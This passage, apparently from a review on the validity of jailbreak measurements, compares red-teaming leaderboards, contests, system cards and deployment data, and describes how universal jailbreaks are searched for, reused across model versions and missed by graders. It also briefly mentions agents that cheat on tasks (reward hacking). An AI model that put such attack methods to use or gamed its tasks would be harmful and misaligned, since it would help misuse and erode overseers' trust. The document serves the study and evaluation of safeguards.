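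The map is more useful when there is almost no direct evidence. With five prompts, it scored 0.67, while the success rate on those prompts scored 0.59. More surprisingly, harmless prompts placed models on the map about as usefully as a typical category of harmful ones. Evidently, models that answer ordinary questions in similar ways also tend to handle dangerous requests in similar ways, perhaps because they share training data and methods.

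Helm and colleagues also tried the simplest form of item response theory, which gives each model one number. With ten or more prompts, this method beat the map alone, which favours a single trait, at least within this test. But combining the two with the direct success rate worked better than either. With five prompts, the average error was 10.8 percentage points for the combination and 12.5 for the one-number method. So when prompts are scarce, the map adds useful information that the one-number method lacks.

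The study took all its prompts from one collection of multi-turn attacks and used only the last message of each, so it shows shared structure across types of harm but not across methods of attack. It also compared two graders, a keyword rule and a language model. The attack success rates they produced had a rank correlation of 0.87 across models, which is encouraging for rankings over a wide range of models.

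The team also tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, under 100 different system prompts. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. The map still helped identify the most vulnerable configurations, and the combined method scored 0.86 at 50 prompts. The map therefore predicts a property of the model and its system prompt together. In a related experiment on defences, the team spent roughly $1,000 on about 1.5 million model calls. Automated searches and stronger models would cost more, but expense alone does not explain why nobody has published a full variance decomposition.

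### Robustness and general capability

Models might also rank in the same order under many attacks because the tests measure something else, such as general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) raised this worry about safety benchmarks in general. It found, according to Gringras's summary, that scores on these benchmarks correlate strongly with scores for general capability. If so, a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

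Later studies of jailbreaks give some support to the idea of one underlying trait. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) had language models attack one another and compared the results with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Attacks succeeded less often against more capable targets. They succeeded more often when the attacker was more capable, with an average rank correlation above 0.84. The success rate against a target can therefore rise as attackers improve, even if the target never changes. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability predicted.

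The relation between capability and robustness also varies with the attack. Among the small models in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), those with higher scores on MMLU, a similar knowledge test, resisted direct harmful requests much better, but larger models were more vulnerable to one of the more elaborate attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found that size did not predict robustness among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Fable 5.1 was both the newest and the least robust of the three Anthropic models. However, size and release date are only rough stand-ins for capability.

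A jailbreak score can correlate with capability and still measure real resistance, because a more capable model may be better at recognising a harmful request in disguise. But a jailbreak test adds little if an exam score would have given the same ranking. Stanford AIMS Lab treats accuracy and robustness to attack as two traits whose correlation has to be measured, but its own illustrations use simulated data. A tester with real data could subtract the success rate that each model's capability predicts and see whether the remainders still correlate from one attack to another. If they did, the attacks would share something beyond capability. The 100 versions of Gemma are a hint that success rates reflect more than capability, since they all used the same weights and differences in general capability are unlikely to explain a range from 22% to 80%.

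## Public leaderboards and human red teams: do independent testers agree?

When one team runs every test, the scores may agree because the tests share requests, software or a grader. Agreement between separate testers is better evidence of convergent validity. In the second half of 2026, several organisations published test programmes that cover models from the same few companies. Nobody designed them as an experiment, but together they allow a rough check of whether independent testers agree.

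### What each programme measures

In July, FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). FAR.AI used software to assemble 1,000 random combinations of known techniques. It tested them on eight requests per domain, then 24, then all 72, discarding combinations that did badly along the way. FAR.AI reports the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak this way.

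Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt will break the safeguards of each of 54 models, with separate scores for chemical and biological weapons. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the data company Scale, reports on 1,849 human-written prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A language model counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

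Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, tested AI agents in an offline sandbox. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each five times on every model. Other models graded the results.

| Programme | Figure published | Models | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, July | Average cost of finding a universal jailbreak | 4 hosted flagships | $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro; none found in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |
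| Gray Swan, December | Chance of a break in one attempt | 54 | Chemical weapons: 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon |
| Scale, November | Share of prompts that produce a violation | 6 | 44% for the highest-scoring model, which is open-weight; under 16% for every closed model; under 1% for the best two |
| Arena, December | Share of runs in which the agent complies | 15 open-weight | From 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash |

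Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that covers 56 models. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which adds common jailbreak techniques. The score is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. This can reverse a ranking based on attack success. For example, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would have an attack success rate of 2%, compared with 6% for a model that refuses 94% and answers 98%. If refusals carried two-thirds of the weight, the first model would score 92 on the index and the second 95.

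The programmes report a price, a one-attempt rate, a compliance rate for agents and a balance of two rates, so there is no reason to expect their numbers to match, though they can still rank the models in the same order.

### A strict threshold and a forgiving grader

FAR.AI's "universal" is harder to achieve than 75% suggests, because its grader misses many real successes. The grader consists of three prompts to GPT-5.4-mini, which check whether a response complies, whether it is relevant, and whether it contains the harmful details on a checklist. All three must pass. Against 600 human labels, the grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates applied to a strong jailbreak, it would have to work on about 98% of requests to be scored at 75%:

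$$a=\frac{0.75-0.023}{0.764-0.023}\approx0.98$$

The true bar is probably lower. FAR.AI balanced much of the labelled sample between responses the grader had passed and those it had failed, and a jailbreak that usually works would produce fewer doubtful responses. Assuming instead that the grader's passes and failures are each right as often as in the sample, the bar is about 80%.

The problem is worst in biology, where the grader missed a third of the real successes. At that rate, even a perfect jailbreak would score 67% on average and fail the test. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak in any of the four models, and the grader's misses may explain that result as much as the safeguards do. The misses can't be the whole explanation, since expert-designed attacks produced ten such jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3.

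The published error rates may also be slightly too low, because reviewers relabelled only the 84 responses on which the grader and the original labeller disagreed. This could raise the measured agreement but not lower it, and agreement rose from 86% to 89%.

### Comparing the order of the models

The programmes' headline results seldom cover the same models. Gray Swan features its newest reports, from November, while FAR.AI tested models that were current in July, and Scale gives its main results by group. Comparing headline results therefore means matching companies instead of models. *aiXamine* (2026), an academic test suite, is useful for this comparison because it covers the same four companies as FAR.AI. It scores models out of 100 on resistance to three attacks, with higher scores meaning more resistance.

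| Company | FAR.AI: model and universal jailbreaks found | Rank | aiXamine: model and score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0 | 1.5 | Claude 4.5: 98.5 | 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0 | 1.5 | GPT-5: 90.2 | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 18 | 3 | Gemini 3: 70.4 | 4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 63 | 4 | Grok 4.1: 78.1 | 3 |

The two models tied at zero share the average of ranks 1 and 2. With $r$ and $s$ for the two sets of ranks, both of which average 2.5, the rank correlation is

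$$\rho=\frac{\sum(r-2.5)(s-2.5)}{\sqrt{\sum(r-2.5)^2\,\sum(s-2.5)^2}}=\frac{3.5}{\sqrt{4.5\times5}}\approx0.74$$

With only four companies, a random order would agree at least that well one time in six. All the agreement comes from one broad division, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google and xAI. The rankings disagree on the order of Google and xAI, and FAR.AI found no difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Gray Swan's limited figures fit the same division, since both of OpenAI's new models have lower break rates than Gemini 4 Neon.

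One exact pair of models appears in two independent studies, and the studies agree on which is more robust. He and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b resisted attacks better than GPT-4o under nine of 11 methods. *aiXamine* reports the same order under all three of its attacks, with gpt-oss-120b scoring 88 and GPT-4o scoring 5 under the PAIR attack.

The same suite makes it possible to calculate the rank correlation between one attack and another across models. For 13 of its models, with $d$ as the difference between a model's two ranks,

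$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{13\,(13^2-1)}$$

The sums of squared differences are 32, 124 and 152, which give the correlations in the middle column below. The last column gives the correlations for only the six models with the highest overall scores.

| Pair of attack sets | 13 models | Best six |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR and Jailbroken | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| PAIR and Cipher | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Jailbroken and Cipher | 0.58 | 0.14 |

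Correlations from six models are very imprecise, but two of the three fall considerably without the weaker models. On the "Jailbroken" set, the best eight of the 13 models are within about one point of each other, so their order means little. But some reversals are large. Claude 3.5 beats Grok 4 by 41 to 23 under PAIR and loses by 72 to nearly 100 under Cipher. A single trait can explain why GPT-4o and Grok 3 do badly nearly everywhere, but not why the order of Claude 3.5 and Grok 4 depends on the attack.

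Fine rankings are unreliable because of interactions and also because the best models fail too rarely for some tests to separate them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or in the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the two tie on its test, whereas the red-team study of Anthropic's models described earlier recorded success rates of 2.72% and 5.76%. The best two models in Scale's test each produced a violation on fewer than 19 of 1,849 prompts. If one had 10 violations and the other 16, the difference could easily be due to chance.

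### Open weights and closed services

The broadest gap the programmes report is between open-weight and closed models. Scale's figures show it, and Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports the same from Gray Swan's tracker. The gap may well hold on average, but whether a model is open-weight is a poor guide to how that model will score. In *aiXamine*, two open-weight Qwen3.5 models score above 99, ahead of every hosted model listed, and gpt-oss-120b is slightly ahead of GPT-5. Arena's 15 models are all open-weight, yet their compliance rates cover almost the same range as Scale's whole comparison.

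The gap also partly reflects how the models were tested. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, so it is comparing deployed systems with models alone. That comparison is useful for estimating what a motivated attacker could get from each, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the classifiers off. But it doesn't show that the closed models' training is better by the same margin.

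The testers are also not entirely independent. The Safety Index includes a version of Scale Labs' *FORTRESS*, a set of 1,010 expert-written prompts, and both Scale and Gray Swan support the risk taxonomy that Artificial Analysis published with its index. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a 2025 test of ten commercial models, used 180 FORTRESS prompts and 200 of its own, and found success rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for Mistral Small. If two of these tests agree, shared prompts may be part of the reason.

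The three newest models with full scores on Gray Swan's front page rank in the same order for chemical misuse, biological misuse and "reward hacking", which is how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. Three models are too few to prove much, but the same pattern across the whole tracker would strengthen the earlier suspicion that jailbreak scores partly measure something more general.

Testers agree more on how models rank than on the scores they get. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had broken DeepSeek R1 with all 50 of their jailbreak prompts. In *aiXamine*, the same model scores 11 out of 100 under PAIR but 83 on the "Jailbroken" set. Both scores place R1 near the bottom of the 13 models in *aiXamine*, but none of the three results could have been predicted from just one of the others.

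The number of turns in a conversation is one likely source of such differences. Scale's prompts are single messages, while Gray Swan also uses longer conversations. In 2026, Cisco tested 15 closed models both ways, with the same software and prompt banks. It advises companies to review by hand any model whose two success rates differ by more than 15 points.

### Do weaknesses survive a new version?

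In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak that someone had published on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The unchanged jailbreak worked on 100% of the harmful requests, and two other attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time. The model refused all requests of the same kinds when they were sent without an attack, so a leaderboard of plain requests would have given it a perfect score.

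This is evidence that a vulnerability can be stable across versions, and a more demanding test of stability than rerunning prompts on an unchanged model. FAR.AI's own report says that word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks should usually become less effective because companies patch them. But the evidence comes from one attack on one company's models, and an old jailbreak that had stopped working probably wouldn't have been published. The result shows that DeepSeek had not fixed a known fault, but not that the success rate of a whole attack library would carry over from one version to the next.

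FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 are more mixed. Expert-designed attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A single figure for "Grok" would have hidden the improvement in biology. The earlier flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI had no universal jailbreaks either, so the difference between companies persisted across at least one version change.

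### What effort measures that a percentage doesn't

Struppek and colleagues also recorded that their three attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes to prepare. The success rates are practically identical, despite this tenfold difference in effort. A success rate describes what happens once an attacker has a method. Measuring the effort needed to get that method can still distinguish models whose success rates are all close to 0% or 100%.

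The simplest model of effort treats the search as a series of independent tries. If a share $q$ of candidate jailbreaks are universal and each costs $c$ to test, an attacker should expect to spend

$$\frac{c}{q}$$

before finding one. In FAR.AI's random search, 63 of 1,000 candidates were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker would need about 16 tries for one and 56 for the other. That is a ratio of 3.5, but the published costs of $58 and $278 have a ratio of 4.8. Testing Gemini cost more in total (about $5,000 against $3,700, if the headline figures are simple averages). Part of the dollar gap therefore reflects prices and the length of responses. If Google halved its prices, Gemini would look less secure by this measure without any change to its safeguards.

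The estimated cost also depends on how the attacker is assumed to work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives $24 for breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who screens each candidate attack cheaply and then confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests, and $954 for one who skips the screening. The order of the models never changed when FAR.AI varied the assumptions, which is reassuring about the calculation. But all the variations reuse the same responses, so they don't test whether another team's attacks would produce the same order.

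For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI gives only a lower limit of about $14,000. When 1,000 random candidates all fail, the share that would work could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and FAR.AI derives the limit from that share. Ten thousand failures would have raised the limit roughly tenfold. The limit depends on how many candidates the tester tried as well as how strong the model is, and it applies only to this search method, which left out adaptive attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, but a buyer who had seen only the leaderboard might have thought the report contradicted it.

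The effort needed to jailbreak a model can also change while the model stays the same. The 15 minutes for DeepSeek-V4-Pro leave out whatever time the jailbreak's inventor spent on the older model. An attacker would have had to repeat that work before the jailbreak was published, but anyone could copy it afterwards. The time needed therefore depends on the model, the attacker and what is public on a given date. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, uses the time his team needs to break a model as his main measure and calls that measure "pretty rough".

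### How much depends on the red-teamer

FAR.AI's leaderboard includes a direct comparison of skill with luck. An experienced red-teamer put together 500 further combinations from the same techniques that the random search used:

| | Universal, random search | Universal, expert | Increase in hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | 12 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | 26 times |

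Attacker skill changed the success rates enormously but barely changed their order. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mostly made fuller use of weak points that random search had already found. This is good evidence for a disposition that shows up at different levels of attacker skill, but both searches used the same building blocks and grader. One person also designed all 500 expert attacks, so we can't tell from this experiment how much two experts would differ.

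Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt, a public competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, drew 4,508 red-teamers. They sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and produced 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% per message. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. If everyone had been equally skilled, a person who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one break, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. So either a small group sent most of the messages or skill varied widely, and probably both. The 2.8% success rate therefore describes the busiest participants far better than the typical one, and a contest that attracted a different few hundred enthusiasts might have reported a different rate.

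The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan counts each message, so an attacker who needs ten messages for one break adds nine failures to the total. Even at a rate of 0.3% per message, many conversations could end in a break.

People hired for one study may differ less from each other than contestants do. If the variance between people is 0.43, as in the multimodal study described earlier, and an average red-teamer succeeds 10% of the time, then one who is a standard deviation better would succeed about 18% of the time and one who is a standard deviation worse about 5%. This variation alone could easily lead two small teams to report rates that differ by half. The best way to measure the difference would be to give several separate teams the same model, goals and hours, but studies that do this are hard to find.

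Red-teamers' familiarity with particular models can favour or penalise those models. Scale Labs acknowledged in notes on an older leaderboard that its red-teamers knew some of the ranked models well and might have attacked those more effectively. It had them practise on three other companies' models, with 212 prompts that it left out of the results. Gray Swan hides the models' names from contestants, which should reduce this bias, although an experienced player may recognise a model by its style.

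Money affects what people look for. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes across 19 challenges and 8.5 million conversations, or roughly 12 cents per conversation, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for the new version of its arena. These sums don't show what a break costs, because most contestants earn nothing. Paying for the number of breaks sends people to the weakest models, while paying for the first break of each model gives them a reason to persist with the strongest. In a bug bounty, where a company pays outsiders for each fault they report, an unclaimed reward may mean that the safeguards held or only that the reward was too small.

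Professional testers have a different constraint, which is time. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). If breaks turn up at a constant average rate, a team that works for $T$ hours without finding one can be 95% confident only that the average time to a break is more than about $T/3$. For the same model and team, that lower bound would be about 10 hours after 30 hours without a break, and about 100 hours after 300.

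## Evidence from deployment: do the scores predict harm?

Even if every tester agreed on a model's attack success rate, the rate might still be a poor predictor of how much harm people do with the model. Testing how well it predicts harm, known as its criterion validity, requires evidence from outside the test. Developers hold most of that evidence because they can compare their test scores with what happens after release, and they have started to publish some of it.

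### From a success rate to expected harm

A jailbreak leads to harm only if several things happen in turn. Someone has to attempt it, and the model has to comply. The filters, account controls and monitoring around the model have to miss it. The answer has to be useful, and the attacker has to act on it. The expected harm over a year is then

$$\text{expected harm}=N\times s\times m\times u\times e\times H$$

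where $N$ is the number of attempts and $s$ is the success rate per attempt. Safeguards miss a share $m$ of the successes, a share $u$ of the missed answers give real help, and attackers carry out a share $e$ of the plans that were helped. $H$ is the average severity of the resulting harm.

| Step | Does an attack success rate inform it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How often people try ($N$) | No | Usage logs, reports of misuse |
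| Success per attempt ($s$) | Yes, if the tested attempts resemble real ones | Samples of real traffic |
| What safeguards miss ($m$) | Only if the test covers the deployed system | Records of blocked requests and closed accounts |
| Usefulness of the answer ($u$) | Partly, if the grader requires useful content | Expert review, trials with people |
| Whether attackers act ($e$) | No | Criminal and security investigations |
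| Severity ($H$) | No, though the choice of requests reflects a view of it | Studies of particular threats |

The other factors can outweigh a difference in success rates. Suppose two services each get 100,000 attempts a year. Service P has a success rate of 10%, and its safeguards miss 5% of the successes. Service Q has a success rate of 2%, but its safeguards miss 60%. If a fifth of the missed answers are useful and attackers act on 1% of those, Service P should lead to about one incident a year and Service Q to about 2.4.

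Multiplying a model's attack success rate by the share of attacks a filter misses can underestimate how many successful attacks get through. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests in jailbreak wrappers to Llama 3.1 8B, and 27 succeeded. They also built a filter that estimates how harmful a prompt is from the model's internal activity before it answers, and set it to block about 5% of harmless prompts. The filter stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. It stopped 35 of the 100 attacks overall, so multiplication would predict that about 18 successful attacks got through, but 23 did. The wrappers lowered the filter's estimate of how harmful the requests were, so most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. The filter still did much better than blocking prompts at random. Also, 27 successes against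 one small model are limited evidence about filters in general.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a guard model (a separate model that screens for harmful content) cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 74% to 3%. Five of the six other safeguards left the success rate within the margin of error of the undefended 74%. The bare model's score would therefore greatly overstate the risk for a customer whose system includes the guard model, but would be about right for a customer using one of those five.

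Account controls limit how many attempts one person can make. If a developer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an any-of-100 rate overstates what an attacker can do with that account, although a determined attacker can open another. The cost of an attack also affects who can afford to keep trying, which is one reason cost estimates like those in the *AI Security Leaderboard* are useful.

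### Severity and ease of execution

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, combine two of the later steps:

$$\text{Expected Harm}=\text{Severity}\times\Pr(\text{execution}\mid\text{model response})$$

They estimate the probability of execution indirectly. They rate how much expertise, equipment, time and legal risk a plan involves, on a scale from 1 to 5, and assume that people are more likely to carry out easier plans. They also rate severity from 1 to 5. A language model assigned the ratings, and people checked the difficulty ratings.

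Chen and colleagues then compared four benchmarks with harmful requests drawn from two large collections of real conversations. The real requests had average difficulty ratings of 1.13 and 1.35, while the benchmarks averaged from 1.5 for SORRY-Bench to 2.1 for AdvBench and HarmBench. The benchmarks therefore contain more plans that few people could carry out, and models refuse those plans more reliably. Among requests with a severity of 3, the success rate against one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models fell from 34.4% for the easiest plans to zero for the hardest. A benchmark full of difficult plans would make such a model look safer than it is against the requests people usually make.

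Developers may have good reasons for this pattern, since they try hardest to prevent catastrophes. The formula is a poor test of whether they are right, because it treats a harm rated 5 as only five times as bad as a harm rated 1, while a successful attack with a biological weapon could be many thousands of times worse than a harassing message. With a realistic severity scale, the rare and difficult plans might account for most of the expected harm. The formula also covers only the last steps toward harm, leaving out how often people try and what safeguards catch.

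Models with equal success rates can still differ in how severe their failures are. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI graded unsafe answers on four levels that combine how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. Models it had trained to give a safe partial answer, rather than only to comply or refuse, produced less severe content when they failed. A success rate would count these failures the same as more severe ones. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates likelihood and severity for a particular user, because advice to take on debt is much more dangerous for someone with no income. That paper covers harm to users rather than harm by them, but attackers also differ in what they can do with an answer.

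It is hard to judge from text alone how useful a jailbroken model's answer would be. Yan, Sun and colleagues, in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, question whether jailbroken models supply real criminal knowledge or only imitate its language. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) had people verify each apparent success and counted only those with actionable harmful content. The resulting success rates were 45.8% for GPT-4o and 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced both.

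### What zero successes can rule out

As mentioned earlier, a test with no successes still puts an upper limit on the success rate. After 300 independent failures, the limit at 95% confidence is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05$$

which is $p\approx0.0099$, or about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.) If attackers then make 100,000 attempts on the released system, as many as 1,000 could succeed. To bring that number down to one, the red team would have to fail 300,000 times.

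Even the 1% limit is too optimistic in most real tests. If the grader misses 23.6% of real successes, as FAR.AI's did on its labelled sample, the limit rises to 1.3%. The attempts may also not be independent. If the 300 attempts consist of ten attack methods applied to 30 requests each, and a method tends to work on all the requests or on none, the red team has run only about ten independent tests, and up to 26% of all such methods could work. If real attackers use methods unlike those tested, the calculation sets no limit on their success rate.

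Content filters can unintentionally shrink a test's sample. *SentryBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in public-safety work, recorded an attack success rate of 0% for GPT-5. But Microsoft's Azure content filter had blocked 11 to 15 adversarial prompts in each condition before they reached the model. The 0% is therefore based on as few as 12 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of 22%. For a customer who always uses the model behind that filter, the blocked prompts also count as failed attacks, so the evidence is a little stronger. But the filter also blocked some of the test's urgent emergencies, which the agent should have acted on, and that customer would be exposed to the same kind of error.

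Testers can learn more from the same number of attempts by sampling in a way that makes failures more common, then correcting the estimate for that oversampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes an efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs and presents it as a guide for deployment decisions. Like the forecasting methods described earlier, this method can't account for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

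### What developers' system cards report

With each major model, developers usually publish a system card that describes its tests and safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, two days after a shorter post on the same model, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic published one card for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that card on the LessWrong forum, the two are the same model, except that Fable has classifiers on top.

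| Test | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: cyber jailbreak prompts | The model's own refusals | GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 59% |
| OpenAI: four outside red-teaming firms | Model with safeguards | No jailbreak that met the criteria |
| OpenAI: biology requests, tested by SecureBio | Model with safeguards | Astra refuses 82.9% of requests it should refuse, GPT-5.6 Sol 66.2% |
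| Anthropic: single harmful requests | Mythos 5.1, without Fable's classifiers | Undesirable answers somewhat more often than from recent Claude models |
| Anthropic: critical-severity jailbreaks | Fable 5.1, with classifiers | No evidence of one |

OpenAI concludes from the cyber jailbreak prompts that Astra is more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is probably true, but the gap between Sol's 59% and Astra's 91.5% may exaggerate the difference. The system card describes a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote specifically to break earlier GPT models. If the 59% comes from those prompts, Sol was at a disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds that the older models' scores don't represent real traffic. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which guards against Astra having learned that attacker's habits but doesn't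 remove the older models' disadvantage.

The two tests with safeguards seem to contradict each other because they defined success differently. Four firms found no qualifying jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks behaviour OpenAI's policies block and leaves the model capable enough to do the work. SecureBio counted any substantive answer to a request on its list, and about 17% of the biology requests it wanted refused got through without any mention of a jailbreak. When testing GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had noted that such answers vary a great deal in risk. Quoting either result alone as the measure of Astra's robustness would be misleading.

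The finding of no qualifying jailbreaks also applies only to those four firms. OpenAI's own red-teamers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. OpenAI then added mitigations, so the released system differs somewhat from the one the red team broke. OpenAI's account of the four firms' work doesn't give the number of attempts either, so readers can't calculate a limit like the 1% above.

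OpenAI concludes more broadly that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". A success rate alone couldn't establish this, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it could. It also bases the conclusion on threat modelling, restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, monitoring, and account enforcement. OpenAI has published a summary of the full argument but keeps some details in an internal report, so outsiders can check some of the inputs but not how much weight OpenAI gave each one.

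A reader of Anthropic's card could easily attribute a result to the wrong system. The disappointing results on single harmful requests belong to Mythos 5.1, and the finding about critical-severity jailbreaks belongs to Fable 5.1. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harm. The gap between model and system can be even wider for cyberattacks. In its June 2026 card for the previous pair, Anthropic explained that when Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber use, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, although Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests such as exploit development. An attacker who gets an answer from Fable 5 may have received help only from the older model.

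The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. For models that could pose systemic risks, its safety and security chapter calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and for evaluations with internal validity, external validity (the results carry over to situations outside the test) and reproducibility. It sets no maximum attack success rate and leaves developers to define what risk they will accept. A fixed set of prompts can fairly easily make an evaluation reproducible, but external validity is much harder to show.

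### Test scores and failures in real traffic

OpenAI has published one of the few comparisons between safety scores and what a model did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A grading model checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including nine kinds of disallowed content. For those nine, OpenAI also had scores from a difficult test consisting of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

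The table shows the share of unsafe answers on the difficult test and the number of violations per 100,000 responses in real use.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate: difficult test | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Hate: real use | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing: difficult test | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Violent wrongdoing: real use | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
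| Extremism: difficult test | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Extremism: real use | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

For hate, the test score and the real violation rate improved and worsened together, but the score's level was misleading. GPT-5.4 scored better than GPT-5 but had more than three times as many violations in use. For violent wrongdoing, the score and the real rate changed in opposite directions every time. For extremism, all four models had a perfect score while the real rate varied widely, which is the zero-success problem in practice.

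Across the nine categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The difficult test correctly predicted the direction in seven. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where the test predicted no change. Without those three, it was right in seven of ten cases, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

This is only indirect evidence about jailbreak scores. The test prompts were difficult conversations rather than deliberate attacks, and the outcome was a grader's verdict on a response, not a harmful act. The rates in real use also depend on what people ask, so they can change even when the model does not. The sample also left out Temporary Chats, business accounts and API access, some of which a careful attacker might well prefer. Still, developers have more information about difficult prompts from their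 own users than about future jailbreaks, so it would be surprising if jailbreak scores predicted real failures much better than these test scores did.

Williams and colleagues instead take real conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. They use the share of bad responses directly as a forecast of the rate after release. This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the same 13 cases, and across all categories its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.75. But one forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, apparently because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment well enough. Overall, the method did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

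Outsiders can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that Chen and colleagues also used. In 64% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two models would do better. But WildChat's users had agreed to the release of their conversations, so people planning serious crimes probably avoided it.

The rate in real use also changed over time. In a typical category, it varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Even so, a single figure for "GPT-5.2 in deployment" would hide considerable variation.

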